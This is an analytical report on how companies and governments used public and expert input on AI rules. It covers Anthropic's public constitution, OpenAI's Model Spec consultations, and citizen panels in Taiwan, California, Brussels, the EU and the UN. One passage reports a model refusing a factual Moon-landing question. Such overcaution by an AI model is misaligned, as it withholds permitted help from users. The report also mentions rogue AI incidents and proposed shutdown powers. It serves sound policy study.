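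Next, an algorithm mapped participants by their votes and divided them into two opinion groups. Staff ranked each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which is the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. This formula protects a minority from having the majority's rules imposed on it. Suppose group A has 80 per cent of the participants and group B the other 20. If 98 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B support a statement, it has 90 per cent support overall but scores only 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.74.

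Staff also had to decide how many statements to keep. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they kept the 95 highest-scoring statements, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent support in each to reach that score. Huang and colleagues chose 95 statements to make training more likely to succeed and the comparison fairer, but they acknowledge that nothing in the votes showed that this was the right number.

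Finally, staff merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging removed repetition that might have shown how much participants cared about an idea, whereas the company's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times. At the stages that required the most judgement, two or three people worked independently and then settled their differences. The participants did not approve the final text.

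About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in the company's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and its instructions were more often about what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the typical statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by about 75 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation might "transcend partisan divides". Part of this agreement probably came from the abstract wording, since few people object to respect or honesty in general. They acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it, and that the team left the model to deal with conflicts between principles. The scoring rule also favoured widely accepted statements, which kept the most disputed ones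 out of the constitution. The constitution therefore gives companies little guidance on questions such as whether free speech should give way to preventing offence.

### Whether the public's model behaved differently

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's, keeping the data, settings and number of training steps the same. These are the main results:

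| Test | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which measure how often raters prefer one model to another. The gap in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues describe the gap in harmlessness as only just statistically significant, though elsewhere they call the models equivalent. The harmlessness gap means that raters would prefer the company's model about 53 per cent of the time, so using the public's principles made the model little or no worse by these measures.

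The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. But the comparison doesn't establish that public participation caused the improvement, because a different constitution written by Anthropic's own staff might also have reduced bias. Anthropic could have tested this by training a third model on a new constitution of the same length, written by staff who hadn't seen the public's.

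The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the company's did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give political opinions more often. If so, this may be what the participants wanted, since they asked for an impartial model rather than one that repeated their own views. The emphasis on objectivity apparently also made the model more likely to answer factual questions. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer.

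These examples suggest that the constitution affected behaviour, but the researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles. They also wrote some of the test questions to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples do not show how often users would notice a difference.

### From OpenAI's grants to its 2025 study

In May 2023 OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI grants, which gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. The company said at the outset that the experiments were not intended to bind its decisions, at least for the time being, so the grants could succeed as research without giving the public any influence over OpenAI's models. In early 2024 it announced an in-house team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work.

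A year later, OpenAI claimed that public input had a more direct influence. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it announced a new version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications". Readers cannot check that claim without knowing which modifications these were.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which followed in August, gives much more detail to check. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their answers in their native language. Staff selected prompts on which people might reasonably differ. Each participant reviewed five to 20 of these prompts, ranking four possible replies to each and explaining the rankings. Participants also scored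 the replies against lists of criteria, some of which they wrote themselves. They didn't have to read the Model Spec, so OpenAI inferred from their rankings whether they agreed with it.

For this, it told an AI model to apply the Spec and rank the same replies. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, which is a natural way to compare rankings, random guessing would have produced 50 per cent agreement. The 80 per cent figure does not measure agreement with the Spec alone, because the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec. If the model still agreed with people, say, 78 per cent of the time, the Spec would account for little of the agreement.

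Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, much as it had been among Anthropic's participants. The disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI probably found these disagreements more easily than Anthropic because it showed people actual replies. Someone who supports both free expression and preventing harm has to choose between them when ranking replies to a request for graphic fiction.

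OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they made the ranking model agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can read only a limited number of responses, and her own preferences could influence the proposals. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have endorsed them.

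### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. The company says it adopted some, deferred some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility.

It distinguishes clarifications, in which participants wanted something the Spec's principles already supported, from changes of principle. One adopted clarification concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate people. The new version allows such content when the user wants it for a broad or unspecified audience, and states that this applies regardless of the topic, politician,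 party or campaign. This makes the rule clearer for requests such as a speech supporting a named candidate.

Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow political content tailored to particular audiences. The company refused because campaigns could use this to target individuals on a very large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same two decisions and concludes that the provider, not the public it surveyed, keeps the final authority.

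In these examples, OpenAI changed the text in response to public input where it already agreed with the participants, but not where they wanted something it opposed. The 80 per cent agreement is not evidence of influence either, because OpenAI had written the Spec before asking for their views.

Even so, the refusal may have been right. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a message tailored to one voter looks harmless in isolation, even if a campaign sending ten million of them would be harmful. OpenAI makes this argument itself, but it could have put it to the participants and asked them again. If support for tailored content fell from 60 to 35 per cent after they considered mass targeting, the refusal would match their informed view. If support stayed at 60 per cent, OpenAI would be overruling them and could no longer justify doing so by saying they hadn't considered the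 risk, so it would owe them a better explanation.

### What remains in today's documents

Anthropic's clearest use of the public's input came in March 2024, when it reported in its technical documentation for the Claude 3 models that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, and credited Collective Constitutional AI as the source. This traceable change to a commercial product's rules matches one of the public's distinctive concerns. But it is only one principle, and roughly half of the public's 95 ideas had been missing from the company's constitution.

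Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long constitution, published in January 2026, that explains the reasons behind its guidance. The company said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Experts may have improved the text, but they do not represent the public. Public contributions are also harder to trace in such a document than in a list. For example, a passage about treating vulnerable people with care could have come from the 2023 participants, an expert or a member of staff.

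OpenAI continues to support public input in general terms. In March 2026, it said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". The next major revision of the Spec came on 29 October, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI described its role as writing the Spec and setting the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models.

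The political clarification is the easiest passage to trace from the public to the Spec, because its earlier and later wordings are both known. It may well have survived the October revision, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, despite many changes of wording. The Spec's values are weaker evidence that OpenAI adopted public input. People in the 2025 study approved of honesty, which the Spec now lists among its values, but the Spec already required honesty when OpenAI surveyed them.

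Mowshowitz also points out that few people would disagree with any of the five values, and that the values often conflict. The Spec's real decisions are about which value takes priority when they do. A survey that asked whether AI should be honest, caring and respectful of human agency would get overwhelming support but leave nearly all of those decisions to the company.

Having published the new text, OpenAI is again asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Critics can still influence the next version, but an open invitation will mostly attract people who already follow such documents, and they may have little in common with the 2025 sample.

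### How much power the public gained

Supporters of these pilots can fairly point to Anthropic's comparison, which suggests that a company can use the views of a thousand ordinary people to train a model without making it worse. This was unclear before 2023. Anthropic also says in a memo that the method makes AI models more transparent, because the company can state in plain language the values it used to steer them. Both companies released data from their participants, and the pilots led to changes in some text, including rules for widely used products.

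Critics can still object that the companies kept control at every stage. They decided whether to consult anyone, chose the question and the participants, and could reject any answer or stop asking. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, and a company that advertised it as public control would invite accusations of participation-washing. Stanford's forums with Meta have the same weakness, since Meta never committed to adopting what participants proposed.

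The companies also asked about only a narrow part of their business. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not give the public a say in how a developer is organised or governed, and that it could distract from the need to do so. A thousand people helped decide how a chatbot should talk about disability, but not whether Anthropic should train a more powerful model or how much risk it could impose on others by doing so.

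OpenAI's rules limit public influence further. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, with the company's rules above those of developers and users, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it would be less likely to adopt public proposals for changes higher in this ranking. Mowshowitz reports that in the October version the Spec is still the only source of top-level instructions. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that nobody else can override. OpenAI has a reason for this, because some of these rules prevent serious harm and a survey could get them wrong, but they are also the rules that people affected by AI have the most reason to want a say in.

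Keeping a veto does not by itself discredit a public input process. Governments usually keep one over the recommendations of citizens' assemblies, and a company has legal duties that survey participants do not share. But voters can remove a government, and the participants in these pilots had no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI. The results can still give a company good evidence of what people want from a chatbot and a good reason to change its rules, but they give outsiders much less reason to accept the rules the company then wrote for itself.

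### A record that outsiders could check

Companies could let others check their claims about public influence without giving up the veto. Before a consultation, a company could publish the revision it would make without public input. If the final text allowed speeches for named candidates, that would be strong evidence of public influence if the draft had prohibited them, but nobody could credit the public if the draft had already allowed them. The company would also name the parts of the document that were open to change, so that participants did not spend time on rules it did not intend to change.

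During the process, it would record each statement that staff removed, merged or reworded, and why. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project partly did this by publishing the participants' votes and the code they used to build the constitution. Other researchers can try a different cut-off, or divide participants into three opinion groups, and see which principles drop out. If most of the principles remained, the constitution would reflect the participants' views more than the researchers' choices.

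Afterwards, the company would list every proposal with its level of support, the decision, who made it and why. Deferred proposals would need a date for reconsideration, since otherwise a company can refuse one by never returning to it. Participants should also see the list and say whether the reasons for refusal persuade them. The October Spec already has a changelog. One entry quoted by Mowshowitz records a change that let users override a rule on controlling side effects. If such entries also named the study, expert or incident behind each change, readers could follow a public proposal from one version to the next.

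A complete record of the text would not show whether the model's behaviour had changed, because OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Suppose a company adopts a public proposal that its model should present both sides of political disputes. It could give the model 500 political questions before and after the change and ask a new sample of the public to judge the answers. If the share of balanced answers stayed at 60 per cent, the proposal would have changed the document without making the model's answers more balanced.

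## What governments and international bodies did with the conclusions

Outsiders can check a government's promises more easily than a company's, because laws and budgets are public. But showing that a citizens' panel or an expert report caused a law is often as hard as tracing the source of a sentence in the Model Spec.

### A scale of uptake

Officials can respond to a recommendation at four levels. They *acknowledge* it when they publicly receive it, *answer* it when they accept or reject it with reasons, and *adopt* it when they write it into a law, a budget or an official plan. It is *put into effect* when someone carries it out. Suppose an assembly recommends that hospitals tell patients when AI has read their scans. A minister who thanks the members has only acknowledged the recommendation. A government that writes it into a regulation has adopted it, but the recommendation is put into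 effect only when hospitals start telling patients.

Governments can adopt a proposal without responding to it, in which case the people who made it may never learn whether they had any influence. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* includes the principle that the commissioning authority should publicly commit to responding to or acting on recommendations in good time, and should report regularly on progress.

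When policy matches a mini-public's recommendations, it is hard to tell whether the mini-public influenced it. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) reviewed 131 publications on how mini-publics affected policy, of which 105 considered whether later decisions matched the recommendations. After a deliberative poll on Canadian energy, policy reflected what participants had wanted, but a closer study by Johnson found that the policy came from bargaining among politicians and interest groups and that the poll had hardly mattered. Officials also sometimes study a recommendation carefully and decide against it, so a mismatch does not show that they ignored it. Only 16 of the publications looked for lasting changes in how governments make policy.

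*Process tracing* is one way to do better, and *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* recommends a version of it based on probability. Researchers look for evidence that they would expect to find if the panel had mattered and would be surprised to find if it had not. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a panel caused a new rule, and that officials would cite the panel in their drafting notes 40 per cent of the time if it did and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. Finding a citation should raise their estimate to 77 per cent. Finding none should lower it only to 21 per cent, because officials often leave no record of what influenced them.

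### What happened to proposals in Spain and Brussels

Several studies outside AI suggest that officials mostly adopt what they already favour. Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed 571 proposals from 39 local processes in three Spanish regions. They counted a proposal as a failure if the local authority formally accepted it but never acted on it. Authorities fully implemented 35 per cent of the proposals, rejected about 31 per cent, and modified or partly implemented a similar share.

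That is a better record than many sceptics would expect, but some kinds of proposal did much better than others. When both the governing politicians and the responsible civil servants completely agreed with a proposal, it had a 46 per cent chance of full implementation, compared with 17 per cent otherwise. Proposals that challenged existing practice did worse than those that didn't (26 against 42 per cent), and expensive ones did worse than cheap ones. Because more than three-quarters of the proposals had full backing from both groups, these figures imply that roughly nine in ten of those fully implemented had it too.

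The researchers gathered their information in 2014, at least three years after the processes. By then, some officials may have wrongly remembered supporting whatever their town ended up doing, which would exaggerate the effect of support. Font and colleagues also warn that badly run processes leave few records, so the reported overall success rate may be too high.

A Brussels case shows how much a citizen panel's measured impact depends on the way researchers count. In late 2017, 40 residents chosen by stratified lottery spent four days at the regional parliament discussing transport and produced 74 ideas for a ten-year mobility plan. *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) compared these ideas with the first version of the plan and with what the governing coalition and the transport minister's party had promised before the panel met.

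| Ideas from the Brussels panel | Number | Fully adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the politicians' agenda | 31 | 20 |
| Extended something on the agenda | 13 | 5 |
| New | 30 | 7 |

The plan at least partly reflected 48 of the 74 ideas, or 65 per cent, and fully reflected 43 per cent. Only seven ideas, or 9 per cent, were both new and fully adopted. A government could truthfully publish any of these three figures as a measure of the panel's influence.

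Even 9 per cent may be too high, because Vrydagh had no record of what the civil servants drafting the plan had been considering. One policymaker involved in the follow-up told him in an interview, "Honestly, content-wise I have discovered nothing." But the policymakers' plan to reduce the role of cars was controversial and the press was attacking their department, so they used the panel to show that ordinary residents agreed with them. This apparently made the plan easier to get through negotiations between ministers.

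The panel therefore had real influence but contributed little to the content. It is less clear whether the panel deserved that influence, because the department had presented its main policy directions to the members before they deliberated.

Selective adoption can also be reasonable. The residents wanted a road toll that only people from outside Brussels would pay. Officials said European law would not allow this, so they replaced it with a charge per kilometre for everyone, which kept the aim of reducing traffic.

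### An uninvited panel at the British summit

The British government did not ask a citizens' assembly for advice when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised one. The group's *Annual Report 2023–24* describes this People's Panel on AI, whose 11 members the Sortition Foundation selected at random. The members attended events at the AI Fringe, a separate programme of talks held alongside the summit, and deliberated with professional facilitators.

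Eleven people are too few to represent the country. If one person in ten holds some view about AI, a random panel of eleven has a 31 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. The organisers partly wanted to prove that such a panel could be set up quickly and fairly cheaply with people who knew little about AI beforehand, and a small group was enough for that.

The People's Panel on AI addressed its recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) reports that members wanted the public to be meaningfully involved in future decisions about AI, and wanted those decisions to consider values as well as technology. Members also singled out the roles of judges and jurors, and court decisions, as critical.

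An executive at techUK, a trade association, promised to "look directly at these recommendations", and two panel members opened its digital ethics conference that December. In March 2024, Connected by Data (2024) claimed that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. These acknowledgements came from industry and campaigners. The organisers' accounts of the panel's influence include speeches, a conference and monthly calls among the members, but no reply from the government, which had never promised one.

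Connected by Data also commissioned an independent evaluation, due to be finished in late November 2023. Working within weeks of the event, the evaluator could judge how well the panel had run but not what ministers would do with its advice. The organisers used the evaluation in a policy briefing, described in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024). In the briefing, they urged that a public review be held in parallel with future summits and that decision-makers treat such reviews as a key input.

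### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

Taiwan's experience is the best case for public processes on AI, because a law followed within months. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to recruit for an online assembly on information integrity. The 447 participants discussed what platforms should do about problems such as fraudulent advertisements, which increasingly used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. They strongly supported making platforms verify who paid for advertisements.

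In July Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to do this and can make them share liability for losses. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, has often credited the assembly. The law put the assembly's recommendation into effect, a result no other public process described here has clearly achieved.

But legislators had already imposed similar duties on investment advertisements in 2023, so the government was moving in this direction before it consulted the public. The assembly may have helped extend the rule to other advertisements, or made it harder for the platforms to resist. Either would be real influence, though less than the sequence of events suggests. The question also suited an assembly unusually well, because most people oppose fraud, the remedy was specific, and the ministry that convened the assembly worked on the policy.

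### California asks residents and experts

California's government modelled its digital democracy programme, Engaged California, on Taiwan's efforts. Its first project, after the Los Angeles fires of 2025, led to 19 recommendations on recovery, and its second collected more than 2,500 ideas from state employees. In May 2026 the state opened the programme to every resident for the first time, asking them how AI was affecting work and the economy and what the government should do (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026).

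Anyone could answer California's questionnaire on AI and work until 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Because respondents selected themselves, they may not have represented the workforce. The state planned to follow the questionnaire with live discussions among a smaller group chosen to reflect the workforce, which could partly correct this. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* reports that the state also used AI to turn the input into policy recommendations.

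In *California wants to hear from you*, the Office of Data and Innovation, the agency running the programme, promised participants that their answers would help shape what the state did next, and said this was "not just another comment box that disappears into the void".

Governor Gavin Newsom released the results on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state promised that the recommendations would "help guide policy decisions" and add to its existing framework. The legislature had passed the laws listed in the announcement before the report came out, so they are not evidence that the state acted on it.

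Participants had been asked about work, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced new protections for workers on 30 September, nearly two weeks before the residents' report was published. Officials could have read the questionnaire answers by then, so the dates do not rule out influence, but nobody can establish it by comparing the new laws with the published report.

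On 18 September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm about rogue AI systems and notes that it revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Four experts advised on the work: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state published the resulting report on 18 November.

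This report was much more specific than the residents' themes. It proposed that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It also proposed powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The proposals were still only recommendations, but Newsom gave them a warmer reception than he gave the residents, presenting them as his own next steps in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

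A series of alarming incidents probably did more to change Newsom's mind than the experts' arguments did. He had specifically asked the experts to explore how dangerous models could be shut down, so their support for a shutdown power partly answered his own question and does not show that they persuaded him. The ideas he was reviving were also two years old, though he needed someone to turn them into a workable plan.

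The residents' wish for accountability and safety rules also fits the November proposals. The Government Operations Agency, which wrote the November report, helps run Engaged California, so its staff could have used what residents had told them. The governor's announcement lists the four experts and the state's emergency services office as those the agency consulted. If the residents' views affected the proposals, the agency could easily show where.

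AB 2103, a bill in the state legislature, addressed this gap. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it covered reports on each deliberation's participants, outcomes and recommendations, and on the follow-up to those of earlier years. Such a report would be most useful if it responded to the three themes separately, because "Hold companies accountable" is so broad that almost any new AI law could count as a response.

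### A European panel on democracy

The European Citizens' Panel that finished on 22 November 2026 was about democratic resilience. AI was only one of its many topics, alongside political transparency, social media, media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises.

The European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe* says that recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 member states, and that members were then chosen at random from the people who were interested. About 150 people met over three sessions between September and November. They were asked to recommend ways to strengthen democracy, as a follow-up to the European Democracy Shield, an existing Commission initiative. According to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy*, their discussions drew on contributions from an online debate and public events. Organisers gave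 members a list of priorities from that earlier stage, one of which grouped AI with digital sovereignty and independent media.

The members agreed on 23 recommendations and handed them to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, security and democracy. The Commission acknowledged them the next day in *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. It gave no detailed answer, but one day was too soon to expect one.

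Previous panels give some idea of what may follow. The Commission said it would annex an earlier panel's recommendations on the EU budget to its legislative proposal, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *European Commission welcomes European citizens’ recommendations for a stronger EU budget*. Commissioners, the European Parliament and national governments would then consider them during negotiations. An annex puts the recommendations in front of the people who decide, but they can ignore it. Boussaguet, whose work Jacquet and Van der Does reviewed, concluded that earlier EU exercises were symbolic and did not affect the main decisions. Point-by-point answers to the 23 recommendations would be some evidence that this has changed.

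### The campaign for a citizens' track at the UN

Connected by Data has taken its proposal for parallel public reviews to the United Nations. It is the interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that mainly targets the UN's new forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign launched a white paper that month, and on 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

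The campaign has many supporters, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, but it is not an assembly. It has no randomly chosen members and no UN mandate, and its conclusions are about procedure. Its list of updates, which runs to early September, does not mention an official reply. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because governments have not agreed to listen to it.

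### Who writes the international expert reports

Expert advice on AI has a more secure place in international politics. The British summit that did not include the People's Panel launched the International AI Safety Report. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and one of its institutes provides the secretariat. Bengio leads a team of independent writers. Participating governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel. Its members comment on drafts, as do outside reviewers from universities, companies and civil society.

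Under Bengio's arrangement, governments can influence the text through their nominees, but the writers have the final say. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets governments weaken sentences they dislike.

The writers record dissent mainly by noting in the text where experts disagree or evidence is thin. Readers can see that a claim is contested, but usually not how many contributors reject it. A Delphi panel's published spread of answers gives a better idea of that number.

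The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments more control over membership. Under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, the secretary-general proposes 40 experts after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the first 40 in February 2026, although the United States voted against. The panel's annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the resolution does not provide for governments to approve the report's wording.

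More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus of 2025, which came out of a conference hosted by Singapore's government. A planning committee that included Bengio circulated a draft, collected comments and revised it to reflect what participants broadly agreed on. It sets out priorities for research on building trustworthy AI systems, assessing their risks and controlling them once they are in use. This method tends to leave out points of disagreement. The participants could agree on what to study partly because they did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is or what governments should forbid.

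### Where policy relies on them

The uptake scale fits these documents poorly because the two scientific reports are not supposed to recommend policies. A government can only use the International AI Safety Report as evidence, not adopt it as Taiwan adopted a rule on advertisements. The "evidence dilemma" the report describes could support either acting early or waiting.

Its influence is easiest to follow through other expert documents. The Singapore Consensus explicitly builds on it, and the report on frontier AI that Newsom requested from a group of academics after his 2024 veto does so in part. When that report came out in June 2025, the Governor of California (2025) thanked the experts for helping to ensure that the state moved forward with safety in mind. Its recommendations included greater transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, reporting of serious incidents and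 independent evaluation. The following month, the sponsor of a narrower bill, SB 53, expanded it to include many of these ideas. Newsom signed the bill in September, and it took effect in January 2026.

This is the clearest case of an expert process on AI safety leading to a law. The final law included versions of the first three recommendations but not the independent audits that an earlier draft had required. That omission is consistent with the Spanish pattern, because audits would have cost companies more and gone further beyond what they already did. The November 2026 proposals include mandatory independent testing.

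The experts' influence is easier to trace than that of the residents' report, because the order of events is public and the bill changed after the experts reported, but it can't be fully established. The senator who wrote the bill had also written the one Newsom vetoed, and he would probably have tried again without the experts. Their report may have mattered most by showing him which version the governor could sign.

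There is weaker evidence that the other documents had influence. A citation of the International AI Safety Report in an official paper shows that officials knew of the report, but they may have reached their conclusion first and added the citation afterwards. To show that the Singapore Consensus had influence, someone would need to find a funder that moved money towards the document's priorities because of it.

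### What uptake seems to follow

Setting the cases side by side suggests several explanations:

| Process | Commissioned by | Participants | Furthest response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel, 2023 | Campaign group | 11 | Acknowledged by industry |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | Ministry | 447 | In effect |
| California expert report, 2025 | Governor | Academics | Partly in effect |
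| Engaged California, 2026 | State government | Open to all residents | Acknowledged |
| California expert report, 2026 | Governor | 4 advisers | Endorsed by the governor |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 | Acknowledged |

Official sponsorship looks close to necessary. The one panel without it received no official response, while the expert report launched at the same summit became a regular publication. But sponsorship is not enough, since the same governor sponsored both California processes in 2026 and received one much more warmly than the other.

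The effect of a process's quality on implementation is harder to assess. In Spain, proposals from processes with facilitators, good information and outside specialists had a 45 per cent chance of full implementation, and were almost 20 percentage points less likely to be rejected than proposals from processes with none of these. Of the three features, only good information had a statistically significant effect by itself. Font and colleagues suggest that an authority willing to pay for a good process is also more committed to acting on it, so the spending may reflect commitment rather than cause success. Among the processes on AI, the European panel recruited participants more rigorously than Engaged California, which used an open questionnaire, but so far both have received only an acknowledgement.

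Timing clearly matters. California's 2025 experts reported while a bill was moving through the legislature, and its 2026 experts worked after rogue AI incidents had made the subject urgent. The residents' report arrived after the governor had signed that year's bills. An earlier report might have had more influence, but organisers who rush a process to meet a legislative deadline may make it worse.

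Agreement with existing policy has the most evidence, because the Spanish and Brussels studies both measured it directly. It also fits Taiwan's advertising law and the shutdown power that Newsom had asked his advisers to explore. It does not explain everything, since Newsom's position changed considerably between 2024 and 2026. Officials' preferences can change quickly after an accident, and people who already have a proposal are then well placed to get it adopted.

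Experts also mostly proposed rules specific enough for a lawyer to draft, whereas California's residents proposed themes. Taiwan's participants supported a specific duty for platforms, which was later adopted. Public processes may therefore have less influence partly because organisers ask vaguer questions, rather than because officials respect the public less. California could test this by asking its next group of residents to choose between three draft liability clauses and checking whether their choice affects the bill.

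The comparison also favours experts because unused government reports are easily forgotten, while unused citizens' assemblies become examples in debates about participation. A fair comparison would start from a full list of both kinds of process, record officials' views beforehand and follow each process for the same number of years.

### Cases that are too recent to judge

Three of the six processes in the table reported in the last two months of the period compared here. California's residents and its 2026 experts cannot show results until the legislature has had a full session, and the Commission has had little time to consider the European panel's recommendations. In the Spanish study, Font and colleagues waited at least three years before judging what had happened to a proposal. By that standard, it is too early for a final judgment even on California's 2025 expert report.

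The UN's scientific panel is in a similar position, because it was created less than a year ago and has just begun its three-year term. The next Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York in 2027. Governments there could give citizens a formal role, rely on the panel's findings in their agreements, or do neither. If they thank both groups but agree to something every large country was already doing, the attendance of scientists or citizens will be weak evidence that either group influenced the outcome.
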